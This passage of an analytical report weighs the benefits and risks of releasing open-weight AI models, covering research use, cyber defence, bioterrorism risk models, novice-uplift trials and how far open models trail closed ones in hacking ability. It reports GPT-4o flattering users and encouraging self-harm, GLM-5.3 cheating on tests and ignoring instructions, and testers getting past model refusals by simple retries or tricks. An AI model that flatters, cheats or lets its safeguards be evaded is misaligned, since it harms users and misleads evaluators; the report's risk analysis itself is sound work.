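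Finding a flaw is also less useful if nobody can fix every copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm. Outsiders noticed even though the model was closed, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month. Developers can get some of the benefits of both open and closed release by giving auditors full access before a release.

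### Which models researchers use

In 2025 some safety researchers argued that releasing open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably still do more good than harm. They reasoned that outside research on these models would reduce the larger danger of humans losing control of much more powerful AI systems. Critics replied that outside researchers had done little work with the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly used models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Supporters of release admitted they were uncertain, but they pointed out that people did use models of 70 billion parameters, and they expected larger ones to matter more as tools improved.

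Dong and colleagues' data mostly support the critics. About 20,200 papers in their sample used an open model of known size, and the median size was 8 billion parameters. The table gives six of the ten most common sizes, and a paper can appear in several rows.

| Model size (parameters) | Papers using it | Share of papers with a known model size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 12,198 | 60% |
| 8 billion | 8,826 | 44% |
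| 70 billion | 4,605 | 23% |
| 13 billion | 3,694 | 18% |
| 32 billion | 2,109 | 10% |
| 72 billion | 1,968 | 10% |

These figures cover language research in general and include several years when few large open models existed. They probably also miss some large models, because Dong and colleagues relied on the sizes stated in the papers, and a name like DeepSeek-R1 doesn't include a size. DeepSeek's models, large and small, appeared in 3,815 papers.

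Three safety papers from 2026 show much the same pattern, though so few examples may not be representative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran its steering experiments on a model with 8 billion. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, used models of 2 to 9 billion on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 would need nearly 60 such cards just to hold its weights at one byte per parameter. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that many researchers cannot run a model this demanding even when its weights are published.

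Better tools are raising the limit, as the other side expected. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reported that existing techniques failed on models above about 10 billion parameters, partly because large models have to run across several processors. It introduced a system that works on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 is 40 times that size.

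Researchers have made some use of the largest open models. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Judging by Dunivin's figures, however, researchers mainly use such models for comparison. In 2026, Kimi models appeared in 4.8% of papers that used several model families and 0.1% of papers that used one. For DeepSeek's models, the shares were 26.2% and 3.0% respectively. Comparing models usually requires only prompting, which researchers can do through a hosted service.

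If most of the research benefit comes from small models, then the benefit and the risk come largely from different releases. A developer could publish a model of 8 or 32 billion parameters, keep its largest one closed, and preserve most of the research that people do now. Someone defending the release of the largest model would have to point to research that only this model makes possible, because the many papers on small models are not evidence for releasing it.

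The separation is probably incomplete. A paper on a frontier model may be worth more than a hundred on small ones, especially if the behaviour it studies appears only in very capable models. Large open models also help to produce small ones. Researchers who ignored the full R1 used an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. And small models keep improving, so one of them may eventually be able to help with a biological weapon. Developers could delay this by removing virology from the training data. They would lose few customers by doing so, because those who need advanced biology tend to choose larger models anyway. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, though one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

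Companies may not want to release the models most useful to researchers. Interconnects, a newsletter whose author works at the Allen Institute for AI, called the institute's fully open 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models crucial for researchers who fine-tune. It said other developers had neglected these researchers' needs since Llama declined and Qwen chose to withhold some of its base models, the versions from before the final stages of training.

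### Private use, small languages and poor regions

A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers can keep patient records in the building and continue using the model when the internet is down. The developer of a closed model can promise by contract not to store data, or set aside servers for one customer, but the hospital has to trust the developer. For a closed model to work fully offline, the developer would have to install it on the hospital's hardware and prevent anyone from copying it.

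Nobody seems to have measured how much private use there is. Casper and colleagues note that this gap makes it harder to compare benefits and drawbacks. A survey of hospitals, law firms and government agencies could supply some of the missing evidence. Much private use probably involves small models, because few such organisations own the hardware to run the largest ones.

Open weights also let people adapt a model to a language that a big developer has little commercial reason to support. They can fine-tune it on local texts without asking permission and publish the result for others to improve. A closed developer could offer fine-tuning as a service, but it would set the price and could withdraw the model later.

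Bengio and colleagues consider open weights critical for letting people in poor regions take part in AI development. But Dong and colleagues found that richer countries tended to use open-weight language models in a larger share of their research papers. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a GDP per person 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year. Among the 20 countries and regions with the most papers, Brazil had the lowest open-weight share, at 23%. Use of closed models had the weakest link with wealth, which makes sense because a paid service requires no local hardware. These figures are correlations and cover only scientists in one field, but they suggest that free weights don't help much without the means to run them, and that cheap hosted access may reach more people.

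By 2025, researchers in poorer countries relied more on models from the era of BERT, which Google published in 2018. Dong and colleagues put these models in a separate category, but anyone can download BERT, and its larger version has only about 340 million parameters. So open weights serve scientists in poorer countries, mostly through old, small models that add almost nothing to the risk of a catastrophe.

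### Defence against cyberattacks

Security teams use AI models to search code for flaws, analyse malicious software and investigate break-ins. They can run an open model on their own machines, without showing unpatched code to an outside company or depending on its service during an attack. They also avoid the filters that developers of closed models use to block dangerous requests. Dong and colleagues warn that such filters can stop legitimate research in sensitive fields.

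Closed models can do much of the same work. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google agent that finds unknown flaws in software and reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. They also describe proposals for AI companies to give defenders early or discounted access.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download anything as capable. This head start would disappear if developers published their strongest models immediately. Open models therefore add most for defenders who are turned away by closed services, cannot afford them, or cannot send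 their code outside their organisation. There appears to be no estimate of how many attacks these defenders prevent. Bengio and colleagues judge the overall balance between attack and defence to be uncertain.

### Power beyond a few firms

If only a few companies control the best models, they decide who may use the models, at what price and for what purposes, and a government can pressure all of the companies at once. Open weights limit this power because nobody can switch off a model that a user has already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the distribution of power and fewer single points of failure among the benefits of open models.

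A closed developer cannot offer a full substitute for open weights, because it can revoke any access it grants. Competition among closed developers helps, and so would laws requiring them to serve all customers on equal terms. But neither protects users against a government that controls the developers.

Some evidence suggests that power is shifting. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share of open-model downloads to independent developers, community groups and, in 2025, Chinese companies. It also warned that DeepSeek and Qwen might come to dominate in turn. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter that week were all open-weight models from China. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, think wide adoption of Chinese models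 may change which countries rely on which suppliers.

Measures like these only show who publishes popular models. Open weights spread control over existing models much more than control over future ones. A company that depends on Qwen can keep its current copy forever, but it needs Alibaba to publish the next version. Training a frontier model still takes enormous computing power, and by one estimate that Hedlin cites, the United States hosts 75% of the world's capacity.

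### Ways to put a value on these benefits

Economists have ways to value things that nobody sells, and three of them could apply here.

Willingness to pay is the most direct measure of these benefits. A survey could ask hospitals how much more they would pay for a model that runs on their own servers than for an equally good one hosted elsewhere. This method suits privacy because the user gets most of the benefit. It works badly for research, which mostly benefits people other than the researcher, and it undervalues help to poor communities, which may greatly need a model but have little money.

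Another possible measure of a benefit is the cost of a substitute. If 500 research groups needed to study model internals, and secure access to closed models cost $200,000 a year for each, a programme to provide it would cost $100 million a year. If the programme gave the groups everything they needed, open weights would be worth at most that much for this purpose, because society could buy the same research for that price. This limit applies only if someone sets up the programme. Otherwise, withholding the weights would mean losing the research itself, which could be worth far more.

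Expert elicitation, in which specialists give numerical estimates with ranges, may be the only practical way to quantify the benefits for safety research and the spread of power. Specialists might estimate how many months of progress in safety research the world would lose if developers stopped releasing models above 70 billion parameters. Including some questions with known answers would show whose judgement is reliable. But the answers may mostly reflect what each expert already cares about. In an earlier overview of open models, CSET observed that when effects are hard to quantify, people tend to focus on the benefits or risks of the issue they consider most important.

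No published study appears to have used any of these methods to value the benefits in this section.

Protection against concentrated power is especially hard to value because, like insurance, it matters mainly in rare and very bad futures. If lasting control of AI by one company or government would cause a $10 trillion loss, and open models lower its yearly chance from 1.0 to 0.9 in 1,000, the protection is worth $1 billion a year. That would exactly cancel the smaller expected loss from an epidemic in the opening example. But no one could determine from any record whether the second figure should be 0.9, 1.0 or, if open models mostly help governments to control their citizens, 1.1. An estimate that counts the rare disasters open models might cause but not those they might prevent is biased against release.

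## From what a model can do to expected deaths

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, but those tests don't measure how much a model raises the probability of a catastrophe or how much loss the catastrophe would cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities but not for the risk itself.

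Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by breaking the accident into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on how to do the same for AI. One reason is that engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas people can use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything.

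An analyst can narrow the problem to one kind of disaster. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, covers only epidemics that "lone wolves" cause on purpose. It counts attacks in which one to five people engineer a virus without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, and which kill more than 10,000 people within three years. It leaves out governments, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so its result probably understates the total biological risk from an AI model with the abilities it describes.

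### The six parameters

Righetti's model is a single multiplication:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to buy the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, where they have to obtain materials and avoid the police.
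- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with the money.

The evidence is best for A. American universities award about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. Righetti multiplied this by 16 (the number of yearly cohorts still of working age and suitably trained), by 0.6 (the share with enough money), and by 3.5 (to scale from the United States to the world), which gives about 87,000 people. After comparing this estimate with private sources, he settled on 150,000.

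L is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a PhD biologist would struggle with a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could learn from online courses. L also depends on how long people keep trying. From past terrorist plots and a survey, Righetti estimated that the number still working halves each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. Survey answers implied that people who worked for at least a year would account for 63% of the STEM graduates' successes. To raise L much, an AI model would therefore have to help people who would otherwise give up within three to six months.

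To estimate O, he drew partly on a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which 21 of 82 individuals succeeded. He argued for a higher rate than the general population's because anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable.

R has the least direct evidence of any parameter. Righetti counts someone as trying if they spend at least a month working to turn a virus into a weapon. He estimated that about two attackers in 30 years might have chosen a contagious weapon if they could have made one, which gives 0.01 attempts a year per million STEM graduates. If such attempts were as common as publicly listed plots to kill US presidents, the rate would be about 0.1 per million. He chose 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.3 for PhD biologists, who are more likely to think of the idea and to expect it to work.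 Forecasters in a survey gave 1 to 100 per million for PhD biologists, but Righetti suspected that some had misread the question and treated their answers as an upper bound. Even the bottom of their range would more than triple the estimated risk from PhD biologists.

E combines a 40% chance that at least one known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounded to 20%. He used 2.5 million deaths for D, based mostly on natural epidemics.

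### Multiplying them out

Righetti's main scenario, "AI Lab and Ops Coach", describes an AI model that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a moderately difficult virus within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

The first test raises L for STEM graduates from 1% to 11%. Righetti added several effects that the tests would not measure. He doubled L for the PhDs and raised it tenfold for everyone else. He also doubled R for both groups without a PhD, because more people may try something that is more likely to work. He left O unchanged because he assumed that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower average talent of the newly capable people.

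The table shows his values, with arrows where the scenario changes them. The last column is the product of the four before it.

| Group | People (A) | Laboratory success (L) | Operational success (O) | Attempts per million people a year (R) | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD biologists | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0060 → 0.0121 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 |
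| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |
| Total | | | | | 0.0081 → 0.0568 |

Multiplying the totals by E (20%) gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.16% without the AI model and 1.14% with it. Righetti instead ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each parameter at random from its range, and got 0.15% and 1.05%.

Righetti's summary tables label O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", the opposite of how the table above uses it. The label appears to be a mistake. His text defines O as a success rate, and if 67% and 26% were the shares stopped, the second result would be 2.7%. The value of O is also uncertain. One of his tables gives 33% for the two groups without a PhD, but a passage in the text suggests 50%, which would bring the second result to about 2%.

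In the PDF version of the report, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti valued each of the 12,000 additional deaths at $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, for a total of about $100 billion a year. That total covers only deaths and assumes no added safeguards. In a further scenario, where AI also helps discover new viruses, expected deaths reach about 50,000 a year.

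Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are lower than his parameters imply. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, and a 1.05% chance gives 26,250. His figures look like the medians of his simulations, which fall below the mean when a few results are very large. Using the expected deaths instead would nearly double the $100 billion.

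His 90% intervals, the ranges he thought 90% likely to contain the true value, are very wide:

| | Without the AI model | With "AI Lab and Ops Coach" |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Without AI, PhD biologists account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks, but in the scenario STEM graduates account for 60%, because there are more than a hundred times as many of them and a much larger share can now succeed. Nearly half of the increase in the yearly chance depends on the assumption that R doubles. If R stayed the same, the chance would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.14%. Capability tests can't check that assumption, because it is about how would-be attackers respond to a better chance of success.

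### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to make estimates with his model. In the group's median estimate, the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. At the same value per life, the 6,000 additional deaths come to about $53 billion a year, roughly half of Righetti's own figure.

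The subject experts, taken separately, thought the AI model would make less difference. Their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. They thought about 350,000 people would be able to make a virus with the model's help, compared with his figure of 981,000. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but it gives an added harm of about $18 billion a year.

The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which may have made their answers closer to his. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap.

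### A survey of 68 forecasters

A larger survey polled people who had not seen Righetti's estimates. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported how likely 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters thought it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. When they assumed that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments go wrong, their median rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

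Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute checked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

The survey does not support the conclusion that the risk was already 1.5% a year. Participants who expected the ability in the 2030s but were told to imagine it in early 2026 may also have imagined much faster progress in every other part of AI. The extra 1.2 percentage points would then include the effects of that progress. Participants may also have assumed that a model able to pass the test could coach a novice through the laboratory work, which is a separate ability.

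*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute put a similar question to a new group of 77 forecasters after o3's result, and that their median was again 0.3%. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The question counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, so the estimate covers laboratory leaks and state programmes, which Righetti's excludes, but its death threshold is ten times as high.

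The historical record can rule out only the highest of these estimates. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic had been 10%, the chance of going thirty years without one would have been only 4%. At 1% a year, it would have been 74%.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can directly test whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work, which is one part of the calculation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Righetti was a senior author of the paper.

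The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals but no instructions. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Three of the five tasks formed the core of a harmless stand-in for making a virus.

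Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, against 55% of the others. They also got further before failing, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence across tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

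Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At the top of the 95% interval for the three core tasks, AI would have raised success from 6.6% to about 17%. That increase of just over 10 percentage points is about the size of Righetti's threshold, so the main result alone does not quite rule out an effect that large. The pooled estimate makes such an effect unlikely for mid-2025 models.

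Putting the trial's estimate into Righetti's model gives a rough idea of how much those AI models might have added to the risk. The pooled analysis suggests a 1.3-fold increase for the three core tasks together. Applying that increase to L for the two groups without a PhD, and changing nothing else, raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.013 percentage points, or 1 in 7,500. The "AI Lab and Ops Coach" scenario adds about one percentage point, more than 70 times as much. The smaller figure leaves out any help to PhD biologists and any effect on how many people try.

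The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to find materials, build a laboratory or hide, and they attempted the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. They were also paid for their time, whereas Righetti assumes most attackers would give up within three months. But they could not study at home and had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do.

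*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had novices answer biology questions and write code for biological problems on a computer. It reported that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of a correct answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their average score rose from 5% to 28%. A developer that relied on this test alone would have expected a much larger effect than the laboratory trial found.

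### How well forecasters predicted the trial

Before the trial was published, the 77 forecasters predicted its result, and every group of them expected AI to help far more than it did. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the 30 superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, now knowing the result. Their median for the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The change was small because the ability of novices is only one of several things that affect the risk, and accidents do not depend on it.

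The forecasters also said their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. Their estimate rises less steeply than the risk in Righetti's model, where raising the graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%, along with the changes he tied to it, multiplies the risk by seven. Part of the difference is that the forecasters' figure includes accidents and state programmes.

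The forecasters expected a success rate of 7% with AI in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. Their record gives little reason to trust these numbers, which could be too high or too low. Forecasters in the institute's first survey expected AI to match the virologists years later than it did, and those in the second overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice

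Sceptics have long argued that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. Olvera applied this to AI in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship and could not get them by reading the whole internet. Some of Righetti's interviewees said new students need months to carry out the procedures even with supervision. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, better AI advice will not raise L much, and the trial's result should hold for later models.

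*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) partly tests this explanation. It uses the trial participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks to examine why those with AI failed at one of the core tasks. They first had to choose the right components and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on part.

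But many of the 56 had asked for several components and later used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 who finished were therefore 41% of those with a workable plan, compared with 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions.

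The 41% may overstate how easy the hands-on part is, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful or better prepared than the rest. The reanalysis mainly shows that the 2025 trial is weak evidence about later models, because part of the failure came from errors that developers have since fixed. It does not show how much a newer model would raise the final success rate.

There are other reasons to doubt that hands-on skill will remain a strong barrier. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it. Righetti noted that much of the evidence for the barrier comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that methods have become simpler since. Jia, Bostock and Mak, who work at SecureBio, argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

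The trial partly supports both sides. Its designers expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because it requires sterile technique and judging the cells' health by eye, yet more than half managed it without AI or a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people can learn some hands-on skills from videos. But more than 90% of participants in each group failed to complete the three core tasks, even though they worked in a laboratory already stocked with everything they needed.

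### How many people would try

The other main objection concerns motive. According to a review that Righetti cites, biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and killing as many people as possible may not serve it. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Bombs and guns are easier to obtain and far more predictable, and lone attackers tend to choose simple plots.

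Righetti accepts most of this, and his model already assumes that such people are extremely rare. He sets R at 0.03 per million, so of the world's 20 million STEM graduates with enough money, he expects fewer than one to try in any given year. But he points to exceptions. Some ideologies, including those of certain doomsday cults and of people who think humanity should die out, would favour indiscriminate killing. Lone attackers have fewer allies to protect. And someone who wants to shock the world may be attracted partly because nobody has done it before.

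The historical record is also incomplete, because police do not always publicise the plots they stop and abandoned plots may never come to light. For one well-known poison, public sources list about one case in the United States every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is at least 30 times as many. If the gap were as large for epidemic weapons, it would matter more than any dispute about laboratory skill.

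The two sides also interpret the small number of past attempts differently. Sceptics think it shows that almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic, but people may also have been deterred because they expected to fail. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed thought the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo might have pursued a contagious virus if modern biology had been more accessible at the time. If difficulty is a large part of why so few people have tried, an AI model that makes success more likely would raise R as well as L, as Righetti's scenario assumes. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' L rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their R rises to 1 per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

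A sceptic can therefore keep Righetti's model and change only R. If R were ten times lower in every group, the chance of an epidemic in the "AI Lab and Ops Coach" scenario would be about 0.1% a year, less than his estimate of the risk without AI. If R were ten times higher, it would be about 11%. Both values lie within or close to the ranges he considered plausible. Further laboratory trials could narrow the range for L, but they don't measure how many people would try. Righetti thinks government agencies are better placed to find out, because they know about plots that never became public.

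## How much of the risk a particular open release adds

In Righetti's main scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% without a capable AI model and 1.05% when people can use one that has no added safeguards. Some of that increase would happen even if every developer kept its weights private, because people can misuse closed models too. A decision about one release depends on how much of the risk comes from publishing those particular weights.

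### What to compare a release with

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the marginal-risk method for open models in 2024. Zhang warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that the method's results can mislead when analysts don't use the same baseline.

An analyst can compare a new open model with the internet, which was the baseline in the laboratory trial with novices. Participants in that trial used closed models without the biology filters, so it measured what AI in general adds. Another baseline is a closed model with the safeguards in its public version. An analyst can also compare the new model with the open models people can already download.

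The risk a new open model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of people who attempt a harmful task succeed with the internet alone, 3% with the best existing open model, 4% with a closed model whose safeguards they sometimes get around, and 6% with the new open model. The new model adds five percentage points compared with the internet, but two compared with the closed model. The two-point figure is the right one for a release decision, because someone who couldn't download the new model would use the best tool still available.

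A simple formula separates the parts:

added chance = U × s × T

- U is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that a model with this ability would add if anyone could use it without safeguards.
- s is the share of that chance that a closed developer's safeguards would remove.
- T is the number of years until someone else would publish an equally capable open model.

Suppose U is Righetti's 0.9 percentage points, safeguards would remove 80% of it, and an equal open model would appear in six months. The release then adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 percentage points in total. If safeguards would remove only 20%, the release adds 0.09 points, and if people can already download an equal model, it adds nothing. The formula assumes a closed model with the same ability is already on sale. If none is, s is 1.

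### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with the larger one (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They modified it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

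Overall, the modified model scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, the modified model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability beyond what open models already offered, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

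The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to existing open models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not modify the other open models in the same way, so the study compared the worst case for gpt-oss with a milder case for the others.

The comparison with o3 may instead understate the added risk. It used a version of o3 without safeguards to represent the most help an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards on the public version. If those safeguards worked well, attackers were getting much less help from o3 than that, and an open model of similar ability added more.

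The study also measured test scores, and nobody knows how much a gain of a few points on a biology test changes the probability of an epidemic. In separate experiments, AI helped novices far more on the Virology Capabilities Test than in the laboratory, so a gain of 3 to 5 points may make very little difference in practice.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the lag by matching each leading open model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. The institute used 70 short tasks that test particular hacking skills, and several simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own over many steps. One of these attacks involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

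The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and got similar results.

| Open model | What the test measured | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks, UK institute | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks, UK institute | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
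| GLM-5.2 | Hacking ability, US centre | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability, US centre | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short hacking tasks, UK institute | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |

The lag had been six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. AISI considers the evidence from simulated networks weaker than the evidence from short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

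A cheaper model can add to the risk even if it is no more capable, because an attacker can afford to run it more often. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and they got past this by trying a few more times.

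### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In its July analysis, AISI could not predict whether open models would soon match them.

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August and published the weights about two weeks later. It had trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, more than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it trailed only those two among the models Z.AI tested.

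OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would speed up cyberattacks. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted that the threat might be smaller than the alarm suggested. In the joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 had not reached the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. With their safeguards off, the best closed models reached it in an average of 20.

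That reassurance soon stopped applying to GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, an open model had nearly matched the April jump in about five months, within the range AISI had estimated for earlier models.

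Fasano and colleagues also found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never bypassed those of the protected Claude models. In the formula, s was therefore close to 1 for simple attacks. It would be lower for skilled attackers, who may know better ways to trick a closed model.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on further tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks but violated instructions in other tests. Cheating may inflate a model's score, so analysts should check how it got its results.

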